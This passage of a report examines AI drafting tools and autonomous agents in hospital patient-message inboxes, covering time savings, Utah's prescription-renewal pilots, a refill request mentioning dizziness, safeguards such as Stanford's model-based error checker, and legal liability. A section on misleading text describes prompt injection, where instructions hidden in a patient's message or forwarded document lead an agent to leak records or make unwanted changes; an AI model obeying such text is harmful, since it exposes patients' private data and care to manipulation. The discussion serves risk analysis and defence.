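| Easy, clinician doesn't use the draft | 30 | 7 hours | 8 hours |
| Hard, clinician doesn't use the draft | 50 | 13 hours | 14 hours |
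| All messages | 100 | 10 hours | 11 hours |

After the tool arrives, replies that use a draft take 8 hours and the others take an average of 11.75 hours. The wait is therefore 32% shorter with a draft, even though the tool has made every patient wait longer and raised the overall average by 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show that results close to Columbia's can occur even if drafts don't speed up any replies.

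The example shows only that selection could explain the pattern. Drafts may really have sped up some replies at Columbia while the extra reading delayed others. Something else that changed around December 2024, such as a rise in messages, could also have lengthened the overall wait. Adjusting for message type would remove some of the selection, but some would remain if clinicians also choose drafts for reasons the record doesn't capture, such as already knowing the answer.

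A fairer test would randomly show drafts for some messages and withhold them for others. UC San Diego's trial came closer to this than Columbia's comparison of used and unused drafts, because it counted all replies from physicians with access to drafts, whether or not they used them. It found no clear reduction in writing time.

If hospitals report only the time for replies that use drafts, they may overlook delays to hard messages. In the example, patients with hard questions wait 14 hours instead of 13. The extra hour would rarely matter for a question about a chronic illness, but it could matter for the woman with the swollen calf. Columbia's researchers measured speed, but not the accuracy of replies or patient safety.

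Drafts may also have changed when clinicians worked. Yesil reports no significant overall change in the share of replies sent after hours. Using a draft was associated with a drop of 3.67 percentage points in after-hours replies to questions about test results that arrived during the day, but a rise of 4.52 points for messages that arrived outside clinic hours. A draft may make it easier to answer from home at night. These results are weaker than the turnaround results because they depend on the definition of working hours. Tired clinicians might check drafts less carefully, but Yesil didn't test that.

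### Do drafting tools create more messages?

Faster, warmer replies could encourage patients to write again, and longer ones may raise new questions. If so, a tool that drafts replies would create some of the work it is supposed to reduce. Tools that help patients compose messages also make writing easier, which could add to the volume. These effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect.

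Most of the growth in patient messages since 2020 must have causes other than AI drafting, because Epic announced its drafting pilot only in April 2023. According to the American Medical Association, primary care physicians received about 10 medical advice messages a week at the end of 2019 and 16 in March 2020, when the pandemic began.

Evidence suggests that fees slightly reduce the number of messages patients send. UCSF began letting clinicians bill for some messages in November 2021 and warned patients of a possible charge before they wrote. Messages then fell slightly, although clinicians billed for only about 2% of threads, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. But Cleveland Clinic's chief information officer says billing hasn't reduced its inbox volume (Bruce, 2026, *Health systems charged for MyChart messages. The inbox kept growing anyway*). Even if a possible charge discourages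 some patients from writing, that doesn't show that faster replies encourage others to write.

UC San Diego's trial provides weak, inconclusive evidence on whether AI drafts change how many messages patients send. The first group to receive drafts sent 713 replies in the three weeks before and 788 in the three weeks after, while the comparison group's count fell from 2,154 to 1,908. But when the delayed group received drafts, its count fell from 781 to 746, while the comparison group's rose to 1,988. These results conflict, and they count physicians' replies rather than patients' messages. A proper test would randomly assign drafting to some clinics and count their patients' messages for at least several months.

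### Where the saved time goes

Managers might respond to claimed time savings by booking more visits or leaving posts vacant. This is conjecture, because none of the studies of drafting tools described here measured it, but the claims are common enough to make it a reasonable worry. Some of them also rest on assumptions. TriageLogic (2026), which sells software that collects patients' messages for clinic staff, announced that one physician group had freed over 37 hours of staff time in three days. The company multiplied 749 messages by an assumed saving of three minutes each, and described the result as an estimate.

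The estimate of time saved per message makes a large difference to a manager's plans. A physician in the busiest quarter gets 53 requests a week, so saving three minutes on each would save her about 160 minutes. If she answered them all, used drafts for a fifth of her replies and saved NYU's 24 seconds each time, she would save about four minutes, minus any time she spent reading drafts she didn't use.

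AJMC reports that an editorial published with the national message count called for research into how drafting and sorting tools affect care quality, patients' trust and clinicians' workload before hospitals adopt them widely. If a manager filled the supposed 160 minutes with extra visits, the physician would have to find most of that time elsewhere. She could do so by spending less time checking drafts, which wouldn't change the hospital's message counts and might even improve her average response time.

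## What changes when the agent acts without review?

A hospital can save more clinician time if it lets the agent act before anyone reviews its work. In the worked example of expected harm, 100 of 100,000 drafts were seriously faulty, but only about 13 faulty messages reached patients, because clinicians left most of the faulty drafts unused and corrected some of the rest. If the software sent every reply without review, u and m would both equal 1, and all 100 would reach patients. The fault rate would have to fall by 87% to keep the number at about 13.

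Faults would probably also be more likely to affect the patient. A patient who reads bad advice can doubt it and ask someone else, but an agent acting without review can move her appointment whether or not she trusts the software. If it makes a prescribing error, the tablets may still come in the usual box from her usual pharmacy, which gives her little reason to doubt them.

| What the agent does | First person who could notice a fault | How to undo it | Use in late 2026 |
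|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a reply | A clinician, before sending | Delete the draft | Common |
| Routes a message | Whoever opens that inbox | Move it back, though the delay remains | In use for administrative messages |
| Answers the patient | The patient | Send a correction, if anyone learns of the mistake | In use |
| Books or moves a visit | The patient, or staff on the day | Rebook, if an earlier slot is still free | In use |
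| Renews a prescription | The pharmacist | Cancel it before the patient takes the drug | State-regulated pilots, with physicians checking at first |

An action in an early row can be more dangerous than one in a later row. For example, routing a message about suicide to a billing clerk could do far more harm than renewing a prescription for acne cream.

### Routing, answering and booking

By April 2026, Emory's automatic routing was running in ten specialties, including primary care, cardiology and psychiatry, according to Snider. The software moves only messages in administrative categories, and people still read them when they arrive. In the neurology pilot, the average number of times a message changed hands fell from 10.1 to 9.0 in one clinical pool and from 10.7 to 8.6 in the matching administrative pool.

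These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, and Snider does not report how often messages were misrouted. The number of handoffs would also fall if a clerk closed a message that a nurse should have seen. Emory's classifier could label a request to move an appointment "because the chest pain is worse" as both scheduling and clinical, and whether a nurse saw it would depend on which label determined the routing.

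Emmie, Epic's assistant for patients, goes further by answering them directly. Becker's Hospital Review reports that at Community Health Network in Indianapolis, Emmie can read only what patients can already see in their portal. The published results measure workload. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago says Emmie cut billing-related messages to customer service by 58%, and at Ochsner, patients' rescheduling saved nearly 750 hours of staff time, or about three minutes per appointment. Neither figure shows whether a patient with worsening symptoms postponed a visit longer than was safe.

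The safety claims come from Epic and its customers. Reid Health's chief information officer says on Epic's website that Emmie draws on the patient's whole history rather than a single test result. An Epic research director told TechTarget that using the chart makes "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety, but the article gives no figures. UC San Diego's test of a similar assistant didn't measure accuracy either.

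If a father asks Epic's chatbot, Ask Emmie, about his son's pink eye, it can put them in the queue for a video visit, where a clinician will soon see the child. If it wrongly reassured him instead, the clinic might never find out, because the care team couldn't read the chats in the version Epic released in spring 2026. Epic kept them private because some patients prefer to ask a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms. But no clinician reviews the replies before patients see them, and keeping the chats private also prevents the care team from catching mistakes afterwards.

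An agent that books appointments can also skip a safety check. TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?* describes agents that help Community Health Network's patients when they give up on booking an urgent care visit online. To book, patients must tick a box confirming that their symptoms are not an emergency, and in the pilot, people who missed the box got stuck. The hospital saw this as friction, which it often is, but getting stuck might prompt someone having a heart attack to call an ambulance.

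Automatic booking can prevent omissions too. Epic's chief medical officer says its software can read a chest X-ray report, record an unexpected finding and book the follow-up appointment, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. A patient with a spot on the lung is probably safer with an unreviewed booking than with a recommendation everyone forgets. Epic also says its tools helped The Christ Hospital in Cincinnati detect 69% of lung cancers early, compared with 46% nationally. This is weak evidence for the software, because one hospital can differ from the national average for many reasons.

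Most other agents that act alone do administrative work. At Advocate Health, they handle parts of infusion scheduling and some messages to patients before treatment, according to the conference organizer HLTH (2026). Mass General Brigham said it had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, according to *Health systems scale AI agents*, published by Becker's Hospital Review in February. In the same piece, a Northwestern Medicine executive said that high-stakes clinical uses were still in the "first inning".

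Diaz (2026) reported in October that Epic was exploring AI agents for routine visits as a way to reduce appointment delays (*Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). This work is at a much earlier stage than Epic's Ergo Visit, which suggests topics and treatment options to a clinician who still runs the visit. Ergo Visit was live at Ochsner and with five other physicians when Epic unveiled it in August (TechTarget, *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM*, 2026).

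Hospitals can also use a platform called Agent Factory to build their own agents without writing code, and early adopters already had it in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. Epic plans to let other companies' agents connect to its software in 2027, but it has not specified which clinical or administrative functions those agents could use, according to Deans (2026) in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*.

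### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone furthest with prescriptions. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, a New York start-up, under a scheme that lets the state waive some laws while a company tests a product. Patients use Doctronic's website rather than a hospital portal. A chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

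The pilot covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. Its exclusions include controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory tests (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug or change the treatment.

In the first phase, a licensed clinician had to authorize every request, although early news reports described renewals without physician involvement. AP found in July that doctors were still reviewing all requests. The company expected to move to full automation soon, but in October *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described reduced oversight as a plan. The results published so far therefore probably describe the AI with a doctor reviewing its work.

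Those results are reassuring up to a point. Yesil reports that physicians agreed with the AI in 91% of cases in the state's early data, and in 97% after a second review, so the second review settled about two-thirds of the disagreements in the AI's favor. The remaining 3% would be 30 in every 1,000 renewals, though the AI may have been too cautious in some of them. Automation bias could also have raised the agreement rate if the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view.

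In the spring, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at most. A clinician had authorized every request, so the record can't show what would happen without one. Doctronic also claims 99.2% agreement with physicians' treatment plans, but that figure comes from 500 urgent care cases that the company reviewed itself, and urgent care is a different task from renewals.

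The planned threshold for dropping advance review may be low. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts it at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts it at 250 patients. If the threshold is 250 patients in total across 192 drugs, it averages little more than one patient per drug. Even 250 faultless renewals in one class would not rule out a serious fault rate of about 1.2%.

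In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot because renewed drugs can have side effects and interactions. The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

In October, Utah announced a second renewal pilot, with the company August AI. It starts with about 148 lower-risk drugs, and the AI can't change doses or substitute one drug for another (FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Clinicians will at first check renewals before they are issued, then in later phases check them afterwards.

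A third company, Nolla Health, has software that writes first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. The next 400 patients' prescriptions are checked weekly after they go out, and then at least 10% are checked monthly. To advance, the software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no patient whose condition should have stopped the prescription, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). If only 10 of the first 100 patients have such a condition, catching all ten is still consistent with a true miss rate of 26%.

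Reviewing prescriptions a week late is reasonable for a cream whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but a week could be too long for a heart drug. Once Nolla's physicians check only 10% of prescriptions, nine in ten faulty ones could escape review, although each still carries a clinician's name.

None of these pilots puts automated renewal into a hospital's inbox. Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have signed framework agreements with the state, which would still have to approve each pilot they propose.

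### A refill request that mentions dizziness

On a Friday afternoon, a 71-year-old man with heart disease asks his clinic to renew his metoprolol. He has one tablet left and wants to use the same pharmacy. In the last line of his message, he adds that since Tuesday he has felt dizzy when he stands up.

Metoprolol slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, so it may be causing the dizziness. Bleeding, dehydration or an abnormal heart rhythm could also explain it. But stopping metoprolol suddenly can bring on chest pain or a heart attack, so leaving his request until Monday is dangerous too. Someone needs to call him that day, ask about fainting and bleeding, have him check his pulse if he can, and decide about the tablets.

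A nurse who reviews a draft has a chance to see the patient's last line about dizziness, though she may miss it. Emory's draft probably wouldn't help her, because its prompt has instructed the model since April not to ask for more information unless another instruction requires it. If routing software treats the refill as administrative, a clerk may be the first to read about the dizziness. An assistant like Emmie could discuss the dizziness and offer a visit next week without anyone at the clinic knowing. A renewal agent could send the pharmacy a prescription for 90 days of tablets within minutes. If the patient fainted on Sunday, the first clinician to hear about the dizziness might be in the emergency department.

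The case for automating simple renewals is still good, since most requests probably have no such last line. Emory handles about 2,400 prescription messages a day. If each takes a minute, an agent could free up to 40 hours of staff time a day, and nurses could use some of it to phone patients like this man. Late renewals also harm patients. Utah's policy office cites an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, though slow renewals can account for only part of that.

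Human review of renewals can also be cursory. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes covering clinicians who work through a queue of requests while paying little attention to recent tests or blood pressure. An agent that asks every patient about new symptoms might catch dizziness that a hurried doctor would overlook.

One argument against letting the agent act without review is that a request can look administrative until someone reads all of it. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash while renewing a prescription, a clinician works out whether the drug is the cause. An agent that extracts only the drug, dose and pharmacy from the man's message would discard the most important part.

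His pharmacy record wouldn't help either, because it would show that he collects his tablets on time. Utah's memorandum says such a record can miss problems such as low blood pressure and a slow heart rate, and acknowledges that recent information matters most in long-term illness. It still recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their health records, partly because the drug list already leaves out the riskiest drugs. That argument is weaker for this man, because the pilot covers drugs for high blood pressure, and even ordinary ones can make people dizzy.

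For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the memorandum proposes questions about bleeding and similar dangers, and any "yes" would send the request to a physician. It proposes no such questions for most blood pressure tablets, although the system is meant to escalate any case where it detects clinical uncertainty.

Suppose 1% of Emory's 2,400 daily prescription messages mention a new symptom, and an agent overlooks it in a tenth of those. Two or three patients a day would get a renewal without any clinician reading about the symptom. Most would probably come to no harm, and the 40 hours of nursing time saved could well do more good than the omissions do harm, but only if the hospital uses that time for patients. Limiting the agent to requests without symptoms doesn't remove the problem, because the agent still has to recognize the symptoms, and urgency classifiers have done poorly on real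 messages. Automation is therefore easiest to defend where the worst likely result of an overlooked symptom is mild, as with acne cream, and much harder to defend for heart drugs, however routine the requests look.

### Misleading text in an incoming message

The prompt combines the hospital's instructions with the patient's message, so a language model can treat part of the message as an instruction. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. The misleading text could come from the patient, someone else using her account, or a document she forwards without knowing what it contains.

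If the agent only writes drafts, a failure will probably produce a strange draft that a clinician can delete. An agent that can open records and act on its own could send private information to the wrong person or make an unwanted change. Athni (2026), in *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care*, cites a warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An inbox agent has the first two by design, and without clinician review it can also send data out unchecked.

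Emmie can access only what the patient can already see, which should limit how much it could reveal if misled. An agent that works for staff may have access to many patients' records. Connecting an agent to outside agents would add another source of untrusted text, and Athni warns that one misled agent can pass its error to others that rely on its output.

Athni describes no case of prompt injection in a clinical inbox and draws mainly on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where people drove much of the activity. The nearest evidence from patient care comes from Utah, which reported that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic when they deliberately misused it. The state judged that the pilot's safeguards greatly reduce the risk to typical users and said that fixed blocks prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled drugs. Prompt injection may not have happened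 in clinical inboxes, or it may have gone unnoticed, since a renewal by a misled agent could look like any other in the log.

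## Which safeguards reduce the harm?

The reply about ibuprofen cannot harm the woman if the software never writes it, if the nurse ignores or corrects it, or if she knows when a swollen calf is an emergency. Safeguards act at these different points, so they lower different terms of the expected-harm formula: the share of drafts with a fault (e), the share of faulty drafts that clinicians use (u), the miss rate (m), or the chance that a faulty message affects the patient (a).

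| Safeguard | Term it lowers | Evidence that bears on it | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold drafts for urgent or sensitive messages | u, which falls to zero for those messages | Tests of urgency classifiers on real messages | The remaining drafts look safe |
| Give the model more of the chart | e | Mayo Clinic's blinded ratings of drafts | The search can bring in wrong data |
| Test the agent on old messages before launch | e | A feasibility report from Johns Hopkins | A test with few rare faults can reassure too much |
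| Link each claim to the chart | m, for false statements | Indirect, from known fabrications | Correct links can make an incomplete draft look complete |
| Prompt the clinician to check | m | Indirect, from Dartmouth's reply forms | Clinicians learn to click through |
| Have a second model check the draft | u or m, depending on what happens to flagged drafts | Stanford's test against one physician | False alarms and shared blind spots |
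| Tell the patient when to seek urgent care | a | Indirect, from ratings of drafts | Patients stop reading a warning they always see |
| Audit drafts and collect incident reports | e, in later drafts | Sampling arithmetic and English incident reports | Help comes late |

The tests in the table measured text, or people's judgements of text, and did not count injuries.

### Withholding the draft

A hospital can set its software to write no draft when a message seems urgent or sensitive, so that the clinician reads the message without an answer already on the screen. This filter can be useful even if it often withholds drafts by mistake. Unlike a false urgency alarm, which takes up a nurse's time, a mistakenly withheld draft makes the clinician lose only the time it would have saved. At NYU Langone, replies that began from a draft were just 24 seconds faster.

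In the study of Medicaid messages, the high-sensitivity screen flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages and missed 12 hazards. It would work poorly as an alarm, but it could be a reasonable way to decide which messages get AI drafts. If drafts appeared only on the 271 unflagged messages, 12 of those (4.4%) would contain a hazard, compared with 8.2% of all messages. The study tested the screen as a way to sort messages, so using it to limit drafts is an extrapolation.

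Filters can miss indirect wording. A filter for the word "suicide" would catch Caroline's message about her mother, but it would miss Deborah's "bad thoughts", Bob's request for Percocet, and the metoprolol request that ended with dizziness. A language model should do better than a word list, though urgency classifiers built on recent models also missed many real hazards.

Staff who know that the hospital withholds drafts for risky messages may assume that any message with a draft is safe. They could then check the 12 hazardous messages less carefully. Withholding a draft also doesn't ensure that the patient gets a good reply, as the medical assistant's message to Deborah showed. The filter would probably help more if it came with an instruction to phone the patient, as Emory's policy on symptoms requires.

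### Finding faults before launch

Fuller chart data probably lower the fault rate, as the Mayo Clinic comparison suggested, but they don't prevent every error.

A hospital can also look for faults by running the agent on messages that patients have already sent. In *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal*, Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for doing this at Johns Hopkins. It runs outside the live record, masks names and dates, and uses GPT-4.1 to identify the writer, categorize the message, flag urgency and draft a reply. The team processed 6,941 requests for medical advice from 497 accounts in a group of older adults. The four tasks together took about five seconds per message and cost an estimated 4.4 cents at most.

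The team didn't measure accuracy, but reading the output exposed faults. The model sometimes attributed a patient's message to a relative because the message mentioned a spouse. Some drafts were long and generic and didn't address the patient's concern. People who tried the tool wanted more information about each patient to judge the output. The masking removed some drug names by mistake, so test drafts may differ from what the same model would write in the clinic. Like any small audit, this kind of test is best at finding common faults.

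### Helping the clinician check

Software could link each claim in a draft to the part of the chart that supports it. In the hepatitis B example, the claim that the patient had received the vaccine would have had no link, and a nurse might have noticed. But a linked chart entry may itself be wrong, and links don't show what a draft leaves out. The nurse reading the reply about ibuprofen could open every link, find every statement correct and believe she had reviewed the draft properly.

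To reduce harm from omissions, the software has to make clinicians think about what isn't on the screen. It could show the patient's message first, ask how soon someone should see the patient, and then show the draft, so that the clinician forms her own view before the draft can influence it. Dartmouth's data offer some indirect support, since nurses whose reply form had a box for symptom questions asked more such questions, though the form may explain only part of the difference. But a clinician who answers "routine" 50 times a day may soon do so without thinking.

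The researchers who interviewed 40 patients about AI drafts recommend that record software stop clinicians from sending drafts they haven't reviewed, according to TechTarget. The software can partly enforce this by checking that someone opened the draft or spent ten seconds on it, but it can't check whether that person considered that the patient might have a blood clot.

Telling patients when to seek emergency care can protect them even after everyone else has missed the danger. Unlike a warning the model chooses to add, a fixed warning doesn't depend on the model detecting the emergency, but patients may stop reading it. A compromise would be to add a specific warning whenever a message mentions certain symptoms, even if the model classifies the message as routine. For example, a message about a swollen leg would trigger a warning to seek emergency care for chest pain or breathlessness.

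### Stanford's error checker

At Stanford, Chen and colleagues built a checker that uses one language model to look for errors in drafts written by another. They first built a taxonomy of the errors a portal draft can contain. Physicians and researchers proposed 37 error codes. OpenAI's o3-mini then compared 1,000 drafts with the patients' messages and the clinicians' replies, and generated 13 more. After a physician merged, split and reorganized the codes, there were 59 in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatization, and accessibility.

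The codes record the kind of error but not its severity, so a wrong name in the greeting counts as much as failing to tell a patient to come in urgently.

To check a draft, the system first searches an archive of earlier exchanges for up to five with a similar patient message. It limits the search by physician, department and specialty, then ranks the messages by how close they are in meaning. A physician reviewed the results for 56 messages and found the retrieved exchanges helpful for about 86% of them.

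The checking model receives these exchanges along with the patient's message, the draft and some chart information, such as the last note. In the first stage, it classifies the draft as containing an error or not and outputs a reason. If it detects an error, it assigns codes from the taxonomy in the second stage, with a confidence score and a reason for its choice.

The team ran the checker on 1,570 drafts, with and without the past exchanges, and had one physician independently label 100 of them. The physician found 102 errors in 57 of those drafts. Flagged drafts were overrepresented in the sample, so 57% is not the error rate among drafts in general.

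| Result on the 100 drafts | Without past exchanges | With past exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 102 | 30 | 59 |
| Errors missed | 72 | 43 |
| False alarms | 102 | 75 |
| Sensitivity (share of errors caught) | 29.4% | 57.8% |
| Precision (share of flagged errors that were real) | 22.7% | 44.0% |

Adding past exchanges nearly doubled both sensitivity and precision, but the better version still missed 43 errors, and more than half of its flags were false alarms. Strict scoring explains only part of this weakness. A flag with the wrong code counted as both a miss and a false alarm, but even when only the domain had to match, sensitivity was 64.4% and precision 59.5%.

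The checker would probably catch a smaller share of errors in an ordinary inbox. It flagged 36 of the 100 sampled drafts, while the physician found errors in 57, so at least 21 faulty drafts received no flag. It flagged only 20% of the full set of 1,570 drafts, so the sample underrepresented unflagged drafts and the errors in them. Reweighting the sample to match the full set gives a sensitivity of roughly 37% to 46%.

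The checker was also better at finding communication problems than problems with clinical reasoning. It flagged communication problems in 32 drafts, while the physician flagged them in 16. It flagged clinical reasoning problems in 36 drafts, while the physician flagged them in 54. The checker often labeled clear instructions as ambiguous. It also missed breaches of local workflow rules, probably because many of them aren't written down. All of these comparisons depend on one physician's judgement.

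The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians had used, compared with 0.69 in those they had discarded. But the used drafts were more likely to omit two kinds of safety advice. Failure to direct the patient to more urgent help was 1.1 percentage points more common, and missing instructions on what to do if symptoms worsened were 0.4 points more common. These two differences rest on very few cases and could easily be due to chance, though they fit the idea that clinicians filter out obvious mistakes better than omissions.

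### Warning or withholding

Chen and colleagues had not yet put the checker into live use. A hospital that did so would have to decide whether to show flagged drafts with a warning or withhold them. In the worked example of 100,000 drafts, 100 of them seriously faulty, clinicians who use 20% of drafts and miss 67% of faults send about 13 faulty messages. If the checker flags 40% of the seriously faulty drafts and the hospital withholds every flagged draft, 60 faulty ones remain and clinicians send about 8 faulty messages.

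If the hospital shows a warning instead, 8 of the 20 faulty drafts in use carry one. If the warning halves the rate at which clinicians miss faults in those 8, and the rate stays at 67% for the other 12, about 11 faulty messages go out. But clinicians may come to trust drafts that have no warning. If they miss 90% of the faults in those 12, about 13 faulty messages go out, the same as without the checker.

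At Stanford's rate, the checker would also flag about 19,600 of the 100,000 drafts, or roughly 490 for every serious fault it caught. Many of the other flagged drafts would contain real but minor errors. A nurse who keeps seeing warnings about tone will probably stop reading them, and may dismiss one about a blood clot.

Withholding the same 19,600 drafts would take up fairly little staff time. If clinicians would have used a fifth of them and saved 24 seconds each time, the hospital would lose about 26 hours and send five fewer faulty messages. These figures are only illustrative, because the 40% comes from errors of every severity and the checker might do better or worse on serious ones. The benefit would also be smaller if clinicians made the same mistakes when writing without a draft.

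A second model may miss the same errors as the first. Stanford's checker uses chart information that was available when the draft was written, so if the chart doesn't mention the woman's knee surgery, neither model can take it into account. The checker also compares the draft with past replies, which could make an omission look normal. Clinicians rarely ask about symptoms in their ordinary replies, so a draft that doesn't ask would resemble most of them. Buying the checker from a different company would not solve either problem.

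### Learning from audits and incidents

A targeted audit could review all messages about new symptoms where a clinician sent the draft unchanged, or look for patients who went to an emergency department within three days of a reply. The second method would also begin to fill the gap in evidence on observed harm. A physician would still have to judge whether the reply had made any difference, since many of those patients would have gone to hospital anyway.

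Incident reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, as they did for antibiotic errors in the two English hospitals. But staff can report that an incident is linked to an AI draft only if they know the message began as one. The record should therefore keep the original draft, the version of the instructions and the clinician's edits with the sent reply. The hospital could also use these records to find and contact other patients who had received the same faulty advice.

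A new California law, SB 503, will apply to some inbox agents. From January 1, 2027, health care organizations that use AI for clinical decision support must monitor its effects and address foreseeable problems, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). The law is mainly about bias, such as worse care for patients of a particular race, sex or age. A hospital could prevent such bias and still overlook an omission by the software that affects all groups equally.

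### Who is responsible for a sent message?

The clinician who sends a reply is responsible for it, even if software wrote all of it. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), physicians in California may use AI but must still meet the standard of care, which is the skill and care of a reasonably careful physician in similar circumstances. The board also refers to recommendations on AI that the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted in 2024, a year before the simulation with planted errors appeared.

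California's disclosure law, AB 3030, relies heavily on clinicians' review. Since January 2025, clinics have had to put a notice at the start of any AI-written message about a patient's health and explain how to reach a human. The law exempts scheduling and billing messages, as well as any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" (statute text reproduced by FindLaw, 2025). It doesn't define that phrase.

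The exemption probably covers most inbox drafts that clinicians send. If a physician read the draft that wrongly described a child's ketoacidosis as a stomach bug, saw nothing wrong and sent it, the law would not require a notice to the parents. Metnick, a partner at the law firm Sheppard Mullin, notes concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics not to let review become a formality. UC San Diego chose to label reviewed drafts, which goes further than the law requires. The Duke experiment on satisfaction didn't test whether a label makes patients more likely to question bad advice.

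California weakened a 2026 bill on the review of AI output before passing it. In April, AB 1979 would have required clinics to ensure that a professional "exercises" independent judgment when approving a decision based on AI output. By July, it required clinics only to take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "retains the ability" to do so, as the Medical Board of California reported in August. The governor signed the weaker version on September 30, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. A nurse with 40 messages and ten minutes left in her shift still formally has the ability to exercise judgment, so the law's effect will depend largely on what regulators accept as reasonable steps.

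Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, warned that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a systematically biased model.

AB 1979 is stricter about software that acts alone and prohibits clinics from using AI to independently perform clinical functions that legally require a license. It exempts reminders and other communication that involves no professional judgment. A chatbot would usually be allowed to move an appointment, but probably not to decide whether a patient with a swollen calf can wait. The law also covers AI classifications that help decide when patients get care, so it would very likely apply to urgency labels like Emory's if a California clinic used them.

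Federal device rules also depend on review. Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of this exclusion in January 2026. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* set out, excluded software must meet four criteria:

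- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software never specifically mentions AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026), so its effect on inbox agents has to be inferred. The closest example may be software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed report summary with a diagnostic recommendation. The FDA may choose not to enforce device rules against such a tool if a health care provider is in the loop (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Inbox agents that write drafts for clinicians could plausibly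 get similar treatment, especially if the drafts showed which chart entries they relied on. Software that gives medical advice directly to patients is more likely to count as a device. The training organization CITI Program describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory".

The fourth criterion works poorly for omissions. A doctor can review the basis for a recommendation to rest at home, but if the draft doesn't mention a clot, it gives her no recommendation about one and no basis to review.

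If a patient is harmed, the hospital or the software company might argue that the clinician should have caught the error. California already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to CalMatters. The bill AB 2575 would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between their own conduct and the injury. The governor vetoed it for other reasons, including doubts about having the state's labor commissioner judge clinical standards, as Holland & Knight report. Defendants can therefore still try the superseding-cause argument.

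The measured miss rates weaken that argument. Courts are generally reluctant to treat a foreseeable event as a superseding cause, and a hospital can hardly call a missed error unforeseeable after a simulation in which most physicians failed to fix each error. The same figures might help an individual doctor show that careful colleagues would also have missed the error, although a common mistake can still be negligent. A simulation with 20 physicians won't decide a case by itself, but a hospital that relies on review should be able to show how many drafts each clinician had to check, how much time she had, and how often its clinicians caught the errors in its own tests.
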